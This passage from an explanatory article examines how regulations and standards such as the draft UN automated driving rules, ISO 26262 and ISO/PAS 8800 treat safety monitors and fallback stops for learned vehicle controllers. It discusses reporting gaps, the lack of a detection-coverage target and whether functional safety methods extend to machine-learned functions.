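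The rules leave the choice of fallback to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment to the global text, proposed in June, that would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, such as through fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or switching off automated functions. Manufacturers would also have to document what each simulation tool covers and where its limits are, which would matter for a monitor whose coverage figure comes mostly from simulated dangers.

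Once vehicles are in service, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. One reportable occurrence is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", normally a safe stop, when one was necessary. Counting these reports would come close to counting failed fallbacks. However, the engineering society SAE pointed out in an April proposal, *ADS* (2026), that the text does not require a report under this item if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place, or if conflicts with other road users occur while it is stopping.

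The robotaxis that stopped in the middle lanes of Wuhan's ring roads might therefore not have counted as failures under this item. Cruise's attempt to pull over with a woman under the car might not have counted either, though the injury would presumably be reportable under another item. Failure reports also don't give a failure rate unless the manufacturer counts successful stops.

Some of these requirements may change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29's automated driving group was still reviewing revised guidance on the rules in September 2026. It also reports a request to amend both texts, with at least two more rounds of changes expected and the final drafts due by January 2029.

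### No target for missed dangers

None of these rules sets a minimum detection coverage for a monitor that guards a learned controller. The percentages in ISO 26262 apply to hardware faults, so a monitor could meet the ASIL D target for latent faults and still miss half of all pedestrians. The UN rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance treats this as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that one method of demonstrating it is better than another.

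For the shuttle, the numerical limits therefore apply to the smaller part of the risk, because dangers that a working monitor misses cause far more harm than monitor breakdowns.

Coverage alone is a poor measure of safety, which is a good reason not to set a minimum. A rule requiring 95% coverage would reject the shuttle, which has 90% coverage and a demand every 10,000 hours, but accept a bus with 95% coverage and a demand every 1,000 hours, even though the bus's monitor misses five times as many dangers per hour. A fixed minimum could also penalise retraining that makes the shuttle safer but lowers its monitor's coverage.

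A limit on missed dangers per hour would avoid both problems, but it would be very hard to verify. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit that ISO 26262 sets for hardware at ASIL C, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a miss. That would take 4,000 shuttles about 20 months, and retraining the controller during that time would invalidate the result. A safety case can combine simulation, track tests and road data, and can cover the controller and monitor together. But two manufacturers can choose different thresholds for the same danger, and an assessor has no common number to judge them against.

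### Can functional safety be extended to learned functions?

Some engineers want to extend the existing methods. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for data and training to those carmakers already follow. Kaczmarek goes further and proposes treating a monitor's errors much as engineers treat valve failures. RVS's argument that ordinary software can have a meaningful failure rate supports this proposal in principle.

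Others doubt that the methods carry over. Functional safety normally involves checking a product against a specification, but street driving has no complete specification. IEC 61508's software part advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Aviation faced a similar concern in 1998, when, according to the FAA, an advisory group worried that analysis techniques for conventional systems might not adequately cover highly integrated, software-based ones. The FAA responded by adding development assurance to the existing calculations. That precedent is only partly encouraging for learned functions. Development assurance looks for errors in requirements, design and implementation, but a trained network has no line of code that an inspector can compare with a requirement about pedestrians.

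The most specific objection comes from Terrosi and colleagues' finding that a monitor's coverage can change when engineers retrain the controller. A monitor's miss rate therefore depends on the software it monitors. A valve's failure rate also changes if someone moves the valve to a harsher plant, but not if someone replaces nearby software.

The two sides disagree more about the learned parts than about the rest of the safeguard. Existing methods already cover the monitor's processor, the switch, the brake connector and a simple fallback that only stops the bus, and they can also cover the monitor's distance test. The dispute is about recognising the obstacle. A probability calculation can include that step if engineers treat the measured miss rate as valid only for one version of the controller on stated routes, and measure it again after each change. Keeping this figure up to date would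 take more work than it does for a valve's failure rate, and none of the standards described here specifies how large a change must be to require a new measurement.
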